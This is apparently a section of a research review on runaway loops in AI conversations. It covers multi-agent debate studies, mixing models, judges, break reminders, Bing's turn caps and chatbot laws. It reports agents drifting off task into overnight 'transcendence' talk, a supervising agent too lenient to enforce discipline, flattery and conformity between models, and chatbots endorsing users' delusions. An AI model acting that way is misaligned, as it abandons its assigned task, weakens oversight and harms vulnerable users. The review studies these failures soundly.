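Field evidence on whether ideas spread themselves among agents is mildly reassuring. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined Moltbook, a social network for agents that had tens of thousands of members at its peak. They found several attempts to start a self-spreading idea but no sign that any had been very successful. Their own attempts on a local imitation of the site also failed, except for a version that used a conventional computer virus to overwrite the agent's instructions, which partly succeeded. Unrelated posts diluted the message, and each repost weakened it further.

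Agents with a job can still talk themselves off task. In Anthropic's Project Vend, Claude ran a small shop in the company's office. In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, another Claude agent acted as the shop's chief executive. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two had chatted all night and that their conversations had spiralled into "eternal transcendence", even though the agents had a profit target. This fits the audits of Claude Opus 4, in which having a task made the spiritual state less common but did not always prevent it.

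Anthropic added the chief executive to impose discipline on the shopkeeper, but the chief executive approved requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them. A supervisor built on the same model may share the tendencies it is meant to correct. Anthropic found required procedures more useful, such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. These procedures addressed bad deals rather than the overnight conversations, so the shop's better results are little evidence of what stops drift.

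The shop probably had little business at night. An operator could run the agents only when an order or a customer's message arrives, which would remove the idle hours and start each exchange with something concrete. But if the agents kept their old conversation in context, a night of talk about transcendence could still distract them from the first order of the morning.

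## Experiments that add a different model to the group

Copies of one model have the same tendencies, so a supervisor like the one in Anthropic's shop may drift along with the agent it oversees. A participant built on a different model may lack those tendencies and disagree with the group. It may also pick up the group's habits or pass its own on to the group.

Suppose three agents each answer wrongly 30% of the time and the group adopts the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 21.6% of the time. If they always make the same errors, it is wrong 30% of the time, so the second and third agents add nothing. *TRACE* (2026) adopts the design principle that an extra agent helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the others'. It also cites an older theorem that agents who start from the same assumptions and honestly exchange conclusions end up agreeing,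 whether or not what they agree on is true. *TRACE* acknowledges that applying such results to language models is a modelling assumption.

In one of Okawa's experiments, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano built share portfolios over seven rounds of discussion. When there was little randomness in their word choice, a shared initial preference for American shares became a group consensus within one or two rounds, and the portfolios performed worse.

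### Swapping one partner for a different model

Ko and Geiping tested what happens when a model talks to a different model instead of its own copy. In each 20-turn debate, one agent argued for and the other against something such as school uniforms or the death penalty. The researchers covered 20 topics, first with a model debating its own copy (self-play) as a baseline, and then with mixed pairs under the same rules.

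They converted every reply into a list of 384 numbers, arranged so that similar replies have similar numbers, and subtracted the average for each topic. A model's endpoint is its last reply in the debate. Self-play endpoints clustered by model, though the clusters overlap more than the main test suggests. That test divides the distance to the nearest other model's endpoints by the model's own spread and treats a score above 1 as separation. But the distance already includes the model's own spread, so the score can't fall below 1. When a stricter version leaves that spread out of the distance, four of the eight models score below 1.

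Two measures describe what happens in mixed play:

- **Partnerward pull** is how far a model moves from its own self-play endpoint towards its partner's, as a share of the distance between the two. At 0 the model hasn't moved towards its partner, and at 1 it has gone the whole way.
- **Contraction** is how much closer together the two models end up than their self-play endpoints were. At 100% they end in the same place, and a negative value means they end further apart.

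In a made-up example, each endpoint has two numbers instead of 384. Model A's self-play ends at (0, 0) and model B's at (10, 0). When the two models debate each other, A ends at (6, 8) and B at (9, 4).

1. The line from A's self-play endpoint to B's is (10, 0), and its squared length is 100.
2. A has moved by (6, 8). Multiplying matching numbers and adding gives 6 × 10 + 8 × 0 = 60, so A's pull is 60/100 = 0.6.
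3. B has moved by (−1, 4), and the line from B to A is (−10, 0). The same sum gives 10, so B's pull is 0.1.
4. The endpoints were 10 apart in self-play and are now 5 apart, so contraction is 50%.

B is the stronger attractor in this pair. Both models have also moved sideways, to a place neither reaches alone, and the pull doesn't include that movement.

Across 17 real pairings, contraction averaged 23.6%, so most models moved closer to their partners but kept much of their own character. It ranged from −1.3% for the pairing of Grok 4.1 with Gemini Flash to 68.0% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano. For that last pair, the published averages imply a pull of about 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano and 0.30 for GPT-4o mini. Sideways movement was also large, but most of it was within the ordinary variation between topics in self-play.

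Claude Haiku moved least, with an average pull of 0.27. It moved every partner further than the partner moved it, though with Qwen 3.5 the difference was small enough to be chance. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, but it appears in only one pairing, so it may move less with other partners.

### Whether the new destination is better

Ko and Geiping had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, score each turn for specific traits, because movement in a space of 384 numbers doesn't show whether a conversation has improved. The table shows how much each model changed its partners' average scores, compared with the same partners in self-play. "Force" means how fully the speaker commits to its claims. Agreement runs from −1 to 1 and the other scores from 0 to 1.

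| Model | Partner's flattery | Partner's agreement | Partner's force | Partner's comments on the conversation itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.10 | +0.15 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.04 | −0.28 | +0.11 | +0.03 |
| Nemotron | −0.02 | +0.17 | +0.17 | +0.04 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.08 | +0.06 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 3.5 | +0.10 | −0.11 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | +0.12 | +0.04 | 0.00 | +0.02 |

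The three models that flattered most in self-play also made their partners flatter more. Grok made its partners less agreeable but more forceful, so it could help a pair stuck thanking each other but would be a poor choice for a pair growing too certain. Only Claude Haiku lowered its partners' flattery, agreement and forcefulness.

Changes over time are closer to what a circuit breaker needs to affect. From the first three turns to the last three, the change in flattery by Claude Haiku's partners was 0.20 lower than in self-play, and the change in their force was 0.29 lower. This is some of the best evidence that a different partner can damp an open-ended conversation. However, the partners' agreement rose 0.13 more than in self-play, and all these scores come from one small judge model, with no published margins of error.

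The transcripts also show that a group can accept an objection without changing course. In a debate about banning mobile phones, Claude Haiku warned Gemini Flash Lite that they might only be reinforcing each other's consensus. Gemini praised this as "a critical metacognitive insight", adopted the same reflective style and went on agreeing. The discussion then became more and more abstract.

No such warning appeared when two agreeable models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite, debated school uniforms. They began with mild compliments and ended by repeating near-identical praise for each other's dedication.

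Opinions didn't generally become more extreme. In mixed debates, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral positions from either side, while Grok stayed strongly supportive. A pair can therefore become warmer or more certain while its stated positions soften, and an operator who tracked only opinions would miss the escalation.

Replacing one partner in a conversation with a different model changes where the conversation goes, and the result depends on the new model's habits. The study did not test adding a third party. For a person, the nearest equivalent to the replacement is switching to another company's chatbot, as Allan Brooks did.

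### Why a third speaker must be hard to move

The two-equation example from the formal models can include a third speaker alongside the user and the chatbot. If the user and the chatbot each divide their attention equally between the other two speakers, and the newcomer stays completely calm, the coupling halves in both directions. The loop then shrinks by about 2% a turn instead of growing by 10%.

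Suppose the newcomer behaves like the chatbot, keeping 80% of its own intensity each turn and picking up 15% of each of the others'. The loop then grows by 10% a turn, the same rate as before the newcomer joined. If the newcomer were half as responsive, the loop would still grow by about 5% a turn. The growth would stop only if the newcomer picked up less than about 1.5% of each speaker's intensity, a tenth of what the chatbot picks up.

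The numbers are invented, and an added model that actively pushed back could do more than one that merely avoided escalating. But adding a model that is only slightly less prone to escalate than the others is not enough. This fits the experiments on self-spreading ideas, where the agents that talked their partners out of an idea had received a warning that made them immune to it.

### How copies settle on the majority answer

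Most research on adding agents concerns multi-agent debate, in which several models answer a question separately, read each other's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. A vote or a judge then decides the final answer. Researchers usually choose questions with known answers, which makes the results easy to score but less informative about conversations that have no right answer.

A 2024 proof by Estornell and Liu, which Ko and Geiping cite, shows that models with similar abilities converge on the majority opinion. This helps when the majority is right and does harm when it is wrong. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) counted both outcomes in 200 debates between copies of one model:

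| Majority before the debate | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right (152) | 146 | 6 |
| Wrong (48) | 5 | 43 |

Discussion left 90% of the wrong majorities in place, which is the main result. It corrected five wrong majorities and overturned six correct ones, so accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.5%.

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found similar pressure on individual agents in logic problems. With every model, agents that started in a correct majority finished with the right answer more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, success rates varied much more between models and depended on whether a group's members could overturn the consensus. Weaker models seemed worse at judging the others' arguments.

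Agreement also overstates how much agents influence each other. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave five GPT-4o agents questions on which they disagreed and asked them to reconsider alone. In 37% of cases, the agent changed its answer without seeing anyone else's. In 29.3% of the remaining cases, or about 18% of all cases, the agent switched to another agent's answer after seeing the others' choices. A test of adding a third party therefore needs a comparison group in which the original participants continue without one, because some would change course anyway.

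### What a different model adds to accuracy

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of copies of one model with groups that mixed Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, over five rounds. The questions came from MMLU-Pro and from CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning. A failed disagreement is one in which at least one agent starts with the right answer but not all agents end with it. All figures are percentages.

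| Group | MMLU-Pro: accuracy | MMLU-Pro: failed disagreements | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | CommonsenseQA: failed disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 66.5 | – | 85.5 | – |
| Two Qwen | 66.6 | 62.7 | 83.6 | 81.7 |
| Qwen and Llama | 65.8 | 55.3 | 81.0 | 80.4 |
| Three Qwen | 72.1 | 31.7 | 85.6 | 43.4 |
| Two Qwen and one Llama | 73.0 | 27.5 | 85.9 | 43.3 |
| One Qwen and two Llama | 70.4 | 33.3 | 84.9 | 51.6 |
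| Three Llama | 65.2 | 36.6 | 84.5 | 49.4 |

Adding a Llama agent to two Qwen agents raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 6.4 points. Adding a third Qwen instead raised it by 5.5 points, so most of the gain came from having a third agent. The 0.9-point difference could easily be chance on a test of 1,000 questions. In pairs, replacing one Qwen with a Llama lowered accuracy on both question sets.

The newcomer's identity mattered more in the opposite swap, where replacing one of three Llama agents with a Qwen raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 65.2% to 70.4%. Qwen is the stronger model on these questions, so the gain may come more from its ability than from its difference from Llama. However, *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that an earlier study by Wynn and colleagues found that debate could lower accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, because agents gave up right answers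 under pressure from their peers.

Debate also takes more model calls than asking once, so a fair test gives the alternative the same number of calls. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares a three-round debate among three agents with a majority vote over nine independent answers. It also classes models by developer and generation and never puts two from the same class in one mixed team, since such models may share many of their errors.

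Debate has often lost its advantage in comparisons like these. *Debate or Vote* attributes nearly all of the benefit to the vote rather than the discussion. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, agents that read each other's full reasoning became individually more accurate, but their majority vote was no more accurate than when they reconsidered alone, and they used 57% more tokens. If several separate opinions do as well as a discussion, an operator can collect them without exposing the new models to the conversation that went wrong.

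### Assigned dissent

An operator can also instruct agents to disagree. Yao and colleagues wrote eight versions of an agent's instructions and tested every combination in pairs of agents. The versions ranged from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently and disagrees when justified to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony ahead of accuracy.

On CommonsenseQA, pairs of Qwen agents instructed to act in roles such as peacemaker or troublemaker scored between 82.0% and 83.9%, compared with 83.6% without instructions. Two peacemakers scored lowest. Mixed pairs of Qwen and Llama scored between 79.0% and 82.1%, compared with 81.0% without instructions, and did best when both were troublemakers. For both kinds of pair, the best combination improved the score by less than the worst lowered it. Even these small gains are probably overstated, because each is the highest of 45 or 81 combinations.

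Instructions to agree therefore hurt more than instructions to dissent helped. Yao and colleagues recommend combining the two roles, since the best settings in their tests usually included a more agreeable member and a more independent one. For a runaway loop, the safer lesson is to remove any instruction to be supportive or harmonious before adding a contrarian.

Dissent also has to last long enough to affect the group's answer. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) reports that agents often only refine the first agent's answer, and that groups tend to do better when their answers vary more. A model joining the group should probably write down its own view of the question before it reads the discussion.

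*Minority Sentinel* (2026) preserves dissent at the end of the debate. It uses agents from different companies with assigned roles, including an auditor that resists conformity and a challenger that looks for unconventional answers. If the group is still split two to one after two rounds, the program sends the whole record to another stage that can overturn the majority. An operator watching for runaway agreement could also use a persistent split as a signal, since a vote or summary can easily hide a lone objection.

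### Judges

Yao and colleagues added a judge that took no part in the debate. The judge, Qwen3-32B, read the debate and had to choose one debater's answer. Adding the judge raised the accuracy of two Qwen agents on CommonsenseQA from 83.6% to 86.7%, and of the mixed pair from 81.0% to 86.5%. Groups of three gained less, probably because they could already settle a dispute by majority. Making the judge more or less agreeable hardly changed its accuracy.

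Failed disagreements also fell by about half in both kinds of pair, from just over 80% to 41% and 36%. Part of that drop comes from how failure is defined, because a standoff between two debaters counts as a failure and a judge always ends it.

This kind of judge improves the decision without changing the conversation. The debaters never receive the verdict, so if they continued, their contexts would contain the same arguments and concessions as before. A moderator that spoke between turns would affect the loop more, but the debaters could also influence the moderator. An operator could get some of both advantages from a judge that keeps its own context separate but can read the conversation and reset or end it.

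### When there is no right answer

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) used 50 opinion questions from international surveys instead of factual questions. Groups of two or three agents discussed each question for four or five turns. Some groups were all copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, and others combined Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines. At each turn, the agent received a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile one to test the other's position, or neither.

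The table shows how often the agents in two-member debates said they strongly agreed with the message they were answering, and how often they leaned towards disagreement.

| Instruction | Copies: strongly agree | Mixed: strongly agree | Copies: lean towards disagreement | Mixed: lean towards disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 92.3% | 70.7% | 5.7% | 14.0% |
| None | 87.3% | 66.7% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
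| Hostile | 16.7% | 9.7% | 12.0% | 43.7% |

Without instructions, even pairs of different models agreed strongly two-thirds of the time. A hostile instruction made copies of the same model qualify their agreement, while mixed pairs more often moved to disagreement. Combining different models with assigned dissent therefore worked better than either did alone. Adding a third member made little difference. Without instructions, three copies agreed strongly 92.4% of the time, and mixed groups of three did so 64.7% of the time.

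Despite the disagreement, agents in every kind of group finished with the answer option they had started with in more than 92% of comparisons. But their support for their own reasoning sometimes weakened. After an objection, Qwen3.8-27B went from completely to mostly endorsing its earlier statement in 46 of 55 cases, while Inkling seldom changed its level of endorsement.

A stubborn dissenter can work as a circuit breaker because it is hard for the other participants to win over, which the arithmetic for a third speaker requires. But if the original participants are equally stubborn, the dissenter will not change their direction, and they may answer its objections politely while continuing as before.

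These debates were also short, and the agents had a fixed question and a list of answers to return to. Across all of Ko and Geiping's conversations, average agreement rose from 0.28 in the first three turns to 0.69 in the last three, while open rebuttals fell by more than half. A test that stops after five turns would miss most of that change. There is therefore much less evidence that mixing models damps open-ended conversation than there is about accuracy, and it comes mainly from one study of pairs.

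### A third voice in a chat with a person

A company could apply the same idea by letting a second model speak in a conversation between a person and a chatbot. The debate experiments help with the design, but they didn't include people, so they can't show whether a person would listen to the second model.

The choice of model would matter a great deal, because models differed widely in how often they endorsed delusions in *DelusionEval*. A newcomer that often endorsed them would probably join the spiral. A developer can run such a test before choosing a model, and should include long conversation histories, because the newcomer would often join late in the conversation. The developer could also show the newcomer only a neutral statement of the claim at first.

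Two chatbots that agree may also be more persuasive than they should be. Suppose a chatbot endorses 90% of true ideas and 30% of false ones. One endorsement should triple the odds that an idea is true. Two independent endorsements should multiply the odds by nine, but if the second chatbot always gives the same verdict as the first, its endorsement adds nothing. A person who treats the endorsements as independent, not knowing that the chatbots share a model or much of their training, would estimate odds three times too high. A badly chosen second chatbot could therefore strengthen a delusion even if it said nothing more extreme than the first.

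A trial could separate the effect of adding a second chatbot from the effect of using a different model. It would randomly assign people with a mild, checkable misconception to continue with one chatbot, have a copy of it join, or have a different model join, then measure their confidence in the misconception a week later. The researchers would also need to record whether people stopped reading the added chatbot's messages, since people can ignore it more easily than an agent whose context contains every message.

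## Break reminders and length limits: trials, products and law

Break reminders and length limits act on how long a conversation lasts without changing its content. Both are cheap to add to a product and easy to write into law. Companies have used them since 2023, and laws in New York, California and China now require reminders.

### Reminders and limits for chatbot users

| Product | Trigger | What the user sees | What the model reads if the chat continues |
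|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, from August 2025 | A "long session" of unstated length | A pop-up suggesting a break | The whole conversation |
| Character.AI, all users | An hour on the platform | A notice asking whether to keep going | The whole conversation |
| Character.AI, under-18s, autumn 2025 | Two hours of chat in a day, later less | Chat stops for the day | The whole conversation, the next day |
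| Character.AI, under-18s, from 25 November 2025 | Being under 18 | No open-ended chat, though old chats stay readable | Nothing, because the chat can't continue |
| Bing Chat, from February 2023 | Five turns | A request to start a new topic | Only the new topic |

OpenAI announced its break reminder on 4 August 2025 in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. The reminder is a pop-up telling users that they have been chatting for a while and asking whether this is a good time for a break. Its two buttons are labelled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", and neither label offers to close the conversation. The announcement doesn't report how many people stop chatting or mention any change to the text that the model reads.

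OpenAI promised to keep adjusting when and how the reminder appears, and it added other measures within a few months. A later OpenAI post lists the reminder alongside retraining of the default model, wider access to crisis hotlines, and a system that passes sensitive conversations to safer models. In September 2025 OpenAI let parents set quiet hours, when a teenager can't use ChatGPT through a linked account. Because these changes came so close together, it would be hard to tell how much the reminder alone contributed to any fall in harmful conversations.

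Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, shows its notice after an hour to all users, not only teenagers, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. The company told Fortune (2025) that it would limit under-18s to two hours of chat a day, reduce that allowance over the following weeks, and end open-ended chat for them by 25 November 2025. It attributed the change partly to questions from regulators. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, says teenagers can still make videos, stories and streams with the characters.

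Minors can also reread their old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. The ban therefore stops the conversation on Character.AI, but a teenager could paste the transcript into another company's chatbot. EMARKETER adds that Character.AI initially judged users' ages from the kinds of character they chose, a method that will probably mistake some adults for minors and some minors for adults.

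### Bing Chat's five-turn limit

Microsoft imposed a much tighter limit on Bing Chat, the chatbot it added to its search engine in February 2023. After a week of public testing, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke replies in a tone the company hadn't intended. Microsoft suggested this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering (a problem of accumulated state) and because the model sometimes reflected the tone of the person asking (a form of coupling).

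Days later, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* announced a cap of five turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. About 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, and most users found what they wanted within five turns. When a user reached the cap, the chatbot thanked them and asked them to press "New topic", according to *Microsoft’s Bing AI Chatbot Is Now Limited To 50 Turns Per Day*.

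Starting a new topic cleared the context, so the measure combined a turn cap with a reset. This dealt with the confusion but not with the model's tendency to mirror the user, who could immediately restate an angry or grandiose message. Only the daily cap could stop a determined user, and it took effect after ten full sessions.

Microsoft began to relax the limits within a week, after users asked for longer chats:

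- The first increase was to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, as Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported.
- A later cap of 10 and 120 gave way to one of 15 and 150, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*.
- By 1 June 2023 the limits were 30 and 300, according to Okemwa (2023), in *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

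The June limit allowed sessions twice as long as those in which Microsoft had first noticed trouble. The higher limit may have been reasonable, because the company was also improving the model and testing a setting for the chatbot's tone. But its announcements don't give the rate of bad replies at any of these limits, so they don't show whether the caps or the other changes made longer sessions safe.

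The median conversation in Moore and colleagues' chat logs was 14 messages long, so the first cap of five turns, or ten messages, would have interrupted at least half of the conversations. The June cap of 60 messages would have left at least half uninterrupted.

### What the laws require

Laws that require reminders measure time instead of turns. If each turn takes two minutes, three hours is enough for 90 turns.

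| Law | In force | Who must receive the notice | How often | What the notice must convey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, General Business Law § 1702 | 5 November 2025 | All users of AI companions | At the start, then every three hours | The user isn't communicating with a human |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Users the operator knows are minors | Every three hours | Take a break, and the chatbot isn't human |
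| China, interim measures on human-like interaction | 15 July 2026 | All users of services with sustained emotional interaction | Every two hours of continuous use | Pay attention to time spent |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Users the operator has reason to believe are minors | Every three hours | Take a break, and the output is artificial |
| Washington, HB 2225, general rule | 1 January 2027 | All users of AI companions | At the start, then every three hours | The chatbot is artificial and not human |
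| Washington, HB 2225, rule for minors | 1 January 2027 | Known minors, and users of chatbots aimed at minors | At the start, then every hour | The chatbot is artificial and not human |

The New York wording comes from the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), which requires the opening notice no more than once a day. The California wording comes from LegiScan's *Bill Text*. The comparison of the three west-coast laws follows Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026). According to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026), Idaho and Nebraska also passed chatbot laws in 2026.

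None of the American laws in the table forces a pause. The governor's summary of New York's law, published by Flack Broadcasting, lists a duty to "interrupt extended use", but a company can meet it with a notice that the user can dismiss at once. New York doesn't require companies to suggest a break to adults, and California and Oregon require them to suggest one only to minors. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

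California's law also applies its three-hour count to "continuing" interactions, and Gluck points out that it is unclear how long a pause must be to restart the count. Someone who spent 300 hours with ChatGPT, as Allan Brooks did, could receive up to 100 reminders at one every three hours. If a short pause restarts the count, the same person would receive none by pausing every two and a half hours.

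China's rules are broader. They require providers to give every user a reminder for every two hours of continuous use, according to the full text in the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). A provider that notices signs of excessive dependence must also tell the user prominently that AI generated the content. The full text does not limit the two-hour reminder to users who show signs of dependence, although the summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) appears to.

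Providers in China may deliver the two-hour reminder as a pop-up or in the dialogue. A pop-up leaves the model's context unchanged, while a reminder in the dialogue may become part of that context and might nudge later replies towards closing the conversation. But a companion character could also deliver the reminder affectionately, which would turn a prompt to leave into another sign of attachment.

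Some provisions regulate more than the length of a conversation. China bars providers from flattering users to the point of emotional dependence and from obstructing a user who asks to leave. Washington requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human or otherwise contradicting the notice. Without such a rule, a chatbot could answer a user's question about the reminder by explaining why it doesn't apply.

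These laws may still not cover a person in a delusional spiral. China's rules exclude work assistants and question-answering tools unless they involve sustained emotional interaction, and many spirals begin with practical tasks, as Brooks's did. The California and Washington definitions depend on what a chatbot can do, so Gluck expects they may cover some general assistants. Oregon's narrower definition covers only systems that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted emotional questions and sustain a personal dialogue.

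### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Most of these laws assume that it helps to tell people they are talking to an AI. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, explained the reasoning in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025). He said that people know a companion chatbot is an AI but begin to treat it as human and develop feelings for it, and that the reminder interrupts this.

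Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute this in an opinion article for the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They argue that people who seek out a chatbot for company already know it isn't human, so the notice gives them no new information. An isolated person may also find it painful to hear repeatedly that their main source of support isn't a person. They want research on when and how to give such reminders before anyone assumes the reminders are safe.

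An experiment supports part of the worry. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI. However, the participants read single messages whose source they might not have guessed. Someone who has used a companion app every evening for months already knows the source, so a notice may have less effect, whether good or bad.

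In his reply, Bores concedes that people know the chatbot isn't human and claims only that an interruption weakens the habit of responding as if to a person. If he is right, a suggestion to rest or call a friend might interrupt the habit just as well, with less risk of making a lonely person feel worse. The argument against the notice is weaker when the chatbot has been claiming to be human, because the notice then corrects a false belief.

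A more basic fault of the usual wording is that telling people a chatbot isn't human doesn't contradict the delusion that a conscious machine has chosen them. James, who thought he was freeing a sentient chatbot from OpenAI, could have read New York's notice every three hours, agreed with it, and kept his belief.

A warning that chatbots tend to agree with their users would be more relevant, since this kind of warning reduced spirals in Chandra and co-authors' simulations. None of the notices in the table has to include such a warning.

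### What a break can change, and what a cap adds

A break gives the person time to sleep, eat or talk to someone, but it does not change the transcript. Any benefit therefore has to come from the break's effect on the person, as Mehta and colleagues' estimates implied.

Break reminders and length limits could plausibly do some good by improving sleep. In the OASIS trial (2017), Daniel Freeman and colleagues compared an online insomnia treatment with usual care in 3,755 university students. The treatment reduced paranoia by about 0.19 standard deviations and hallucinations by about 0.24. These effects are small, but better sleep probably caused them, because the students were assigned at random.

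In *Disrupting Sleep* (2018), Sarah Reeve and colleagues restricted volunteers to four hours' sleep a night for three nights. Paranoia and hallucinations increased, but grandiosity didn't clearly change. Rest might therefore help someone who fears being watched more than someone convinced they've made a world-changing discovery. However, the volunteers weren't in a delusional spiral, and three nights of short sleep are milder than weeks of it.

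If sleep is the main benefit, the time of day matters more than the length of the session. A reminder after three hours may appear in the afternoon, and a person who opens the chatbot at midnight may not see one until 3 a.m. OpenAI's quiet hours target nighttime use, but only for teenagers whose parents turn them on.

A hard cap guarantees a break, even for people who would dismiss a reminder. The two-equation example from the formal models shows how much the cap's effect depends on what happens between sessions. Suppose the loop runs for a fixed number of turns each day and then stops until the next morning. The table shows the highest daily cap at which the loop still shrinks from one day to the next.

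| Overnight change | Highest daily cap |
|---|---|
| None | No cap is low enough |
| User calms down by half, context stays | 3 turns |
| User stays the same, program clears the context | 5 turns |
| User calms down by half, program clears the context | 12 turns |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a cap should be combined with clearing the context. When the user calms down overnight, clearing the context allows a cap four times as high. Keeping the transcript requires a very low cap, because the chatbot works the user up again each morning.

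A limit of two hours a day, like Character.AI's first limit for minors, would have allowed Brooks at most 42 hours in three weeks instead of 300. That would have left him more time for sleep and other people. But it would not have made ChatGPT more likely to correct him during those 42 hours, and he could have continued with another company's chatbot once he reached the limit. The turn limits that developers set for agents are harder to evade, because an agent can't switch to a different product unless its operator allows it.

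### Trials with chatbot users

In their announcements, OpenAI and Microsoft report no test of whether reminders or caps weaken a false belief. The case for using either against delusional spirals is therefore inferred from milder problems and other products.

One large trial of chatbot use is indirectly relevant to break reminders and length limits. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues followed 981 people for four weeks, randomly assigning each to a type of conversation and to either text or one of two kinds of voice. People who chose to use the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence, and less contact with other people.

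The researchers assigned the kind of use but not the amount. Loneliness may have led people to talk to the chatbot for longer, in which case a limit would reduce their use without addressing the loneliness. A better test would randomly assign ordinary users to a daily limit or no limit, then measure their sleep, loneliness and confidence in a few checkable beliefs.

### Pop-up messages in gambling

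Gambling companies have interrupted long sessions with pop-ups for years. Michael Auer, Doris Malischnig and Mark Griffiths (2014) studied an online casino that began showing a message after 1,000 consecutive slot-machine games. They compared 400,000 sessions from before the change with 400,000 from after it. Only about 1% of the sessions that reached 1,000 games ended at the message, though this was roughly nine times the share that had ended at that point before.

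Better wording helped a little. In a 2015 study of 1.6 million sessions, Auer and Griffiths compared a simple message with one that also told players how unusual such a long session was and addressed common false beliefs about winning. Players stopped in 0.67% of the sessions that reached the simple message and 1.39% of those that reached the fuller one.

Laboratory results look much stronger. In a 2021 meta-analysis of 18 studies, Benjamin Bjørseth and colleagues found that pop-ups changed gambling behaviour by about half a standard deviation. Many of the experiments used simulated gambling, in which participants have less reason to continue. They also measured outcomes such as bet size, whereas the casino studies counted only people who quit immediately. The effect of a chatbot reminder is likely to be closer to the casino result, because a person in a spiral has a real stake in continuing.

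A pause can even backfire. In *Breaks in Play* (2016), Alex Blaszczynski and colleagues found that students playing computer blackjack had a stronger craving to continue after an eight-minute break, with no message about gambling, than after no break. A chatbot that stops in the middle of a supposed discovery might have the same effect, particularly if the user knows exactly when the conversation can resume.

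### Screen-time limits

Evidence from phones is more encouraging for limits that people want. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American adults and offered some of them a tool for setting their own daily limits on social media and similar apps. The tool reduced use of those apps by about 16%, even though people could postpone a limit when they reached it.

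The app one sec adds a short pause each time someone opens an app they have chosen to use less. David Grüning, Frederik Riedel and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen (2023) examined six weeks of data from 280 users. Users closed the target app after the pause in 36% of cases, and by the sixth week they tried to open it 37% less often than in the first. These figures had no comparison group, and the users had installed one sec because they wanted to cut down.

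A follow-up experiment by the same researchers measured the effect of each part of the intervention separately. The option to leave had the largest effect, the delay had a smaller one, and a message inviting people to reflect had little effect. ChatGPT's pop-up has the message but no button for leaving. A button that saves the conversation and closes it would be an easy improvement to test.

Prompts that users didn't ask for seem to have less effect. In 2024, NPR reported on internal TikTok documents from a Kentucky lawsuit that described a prompt asking teenagers to stop or enter a passcode after a default of 60 minutes. In the company's test, average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107. Of these examples, this prompt is the closest to a reminder required by law, because it reached everyone in an age group, whether or not they wanted to cut down.

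All of this evidence concerns time, money or craving, but a delusional spiral also involves a belief. A gambler stops losing money after closing the casino's website, whereas a person who closes a chatbot may keep acting on the belief, for example by spending the evening writing to the authorities about a supposed discovery. A chatbot can also discuss a warning with its user, which a slot machine can't. Both differences suggest that reminders will do less for a delusion than for a habit. But a chatbot user can lose interest in a theory after a few days away from it, and measuring time spent wouldn't capture that benefit.

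### When governments restrict minors

China's earlier limits on video games are the closest large test of a legal cap. In 2019 the government restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online games on most days. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) studied more than seven billion hours of play across one part of the industry and found no overall fall in heavy gaming. Heavy play on an account was 1.14 times as likely in a given week after the rule took effect as before it. The data didn't record players' ages, so the study could have missed a fall among minors.

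Children can evade such limits by registering with an adult's details. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) reports the same weakness in the companion app Maoxiang, which also lets users identify themselves as minors and makes its restricted mode largely optional. Turning that mode on leaves only four characters, all tutors or homework helpers. China's new rules go beyond time limits for minors by banning virtual partners and relatives for anyone under 18 and requiring parental consent for other companion services for children under 14.

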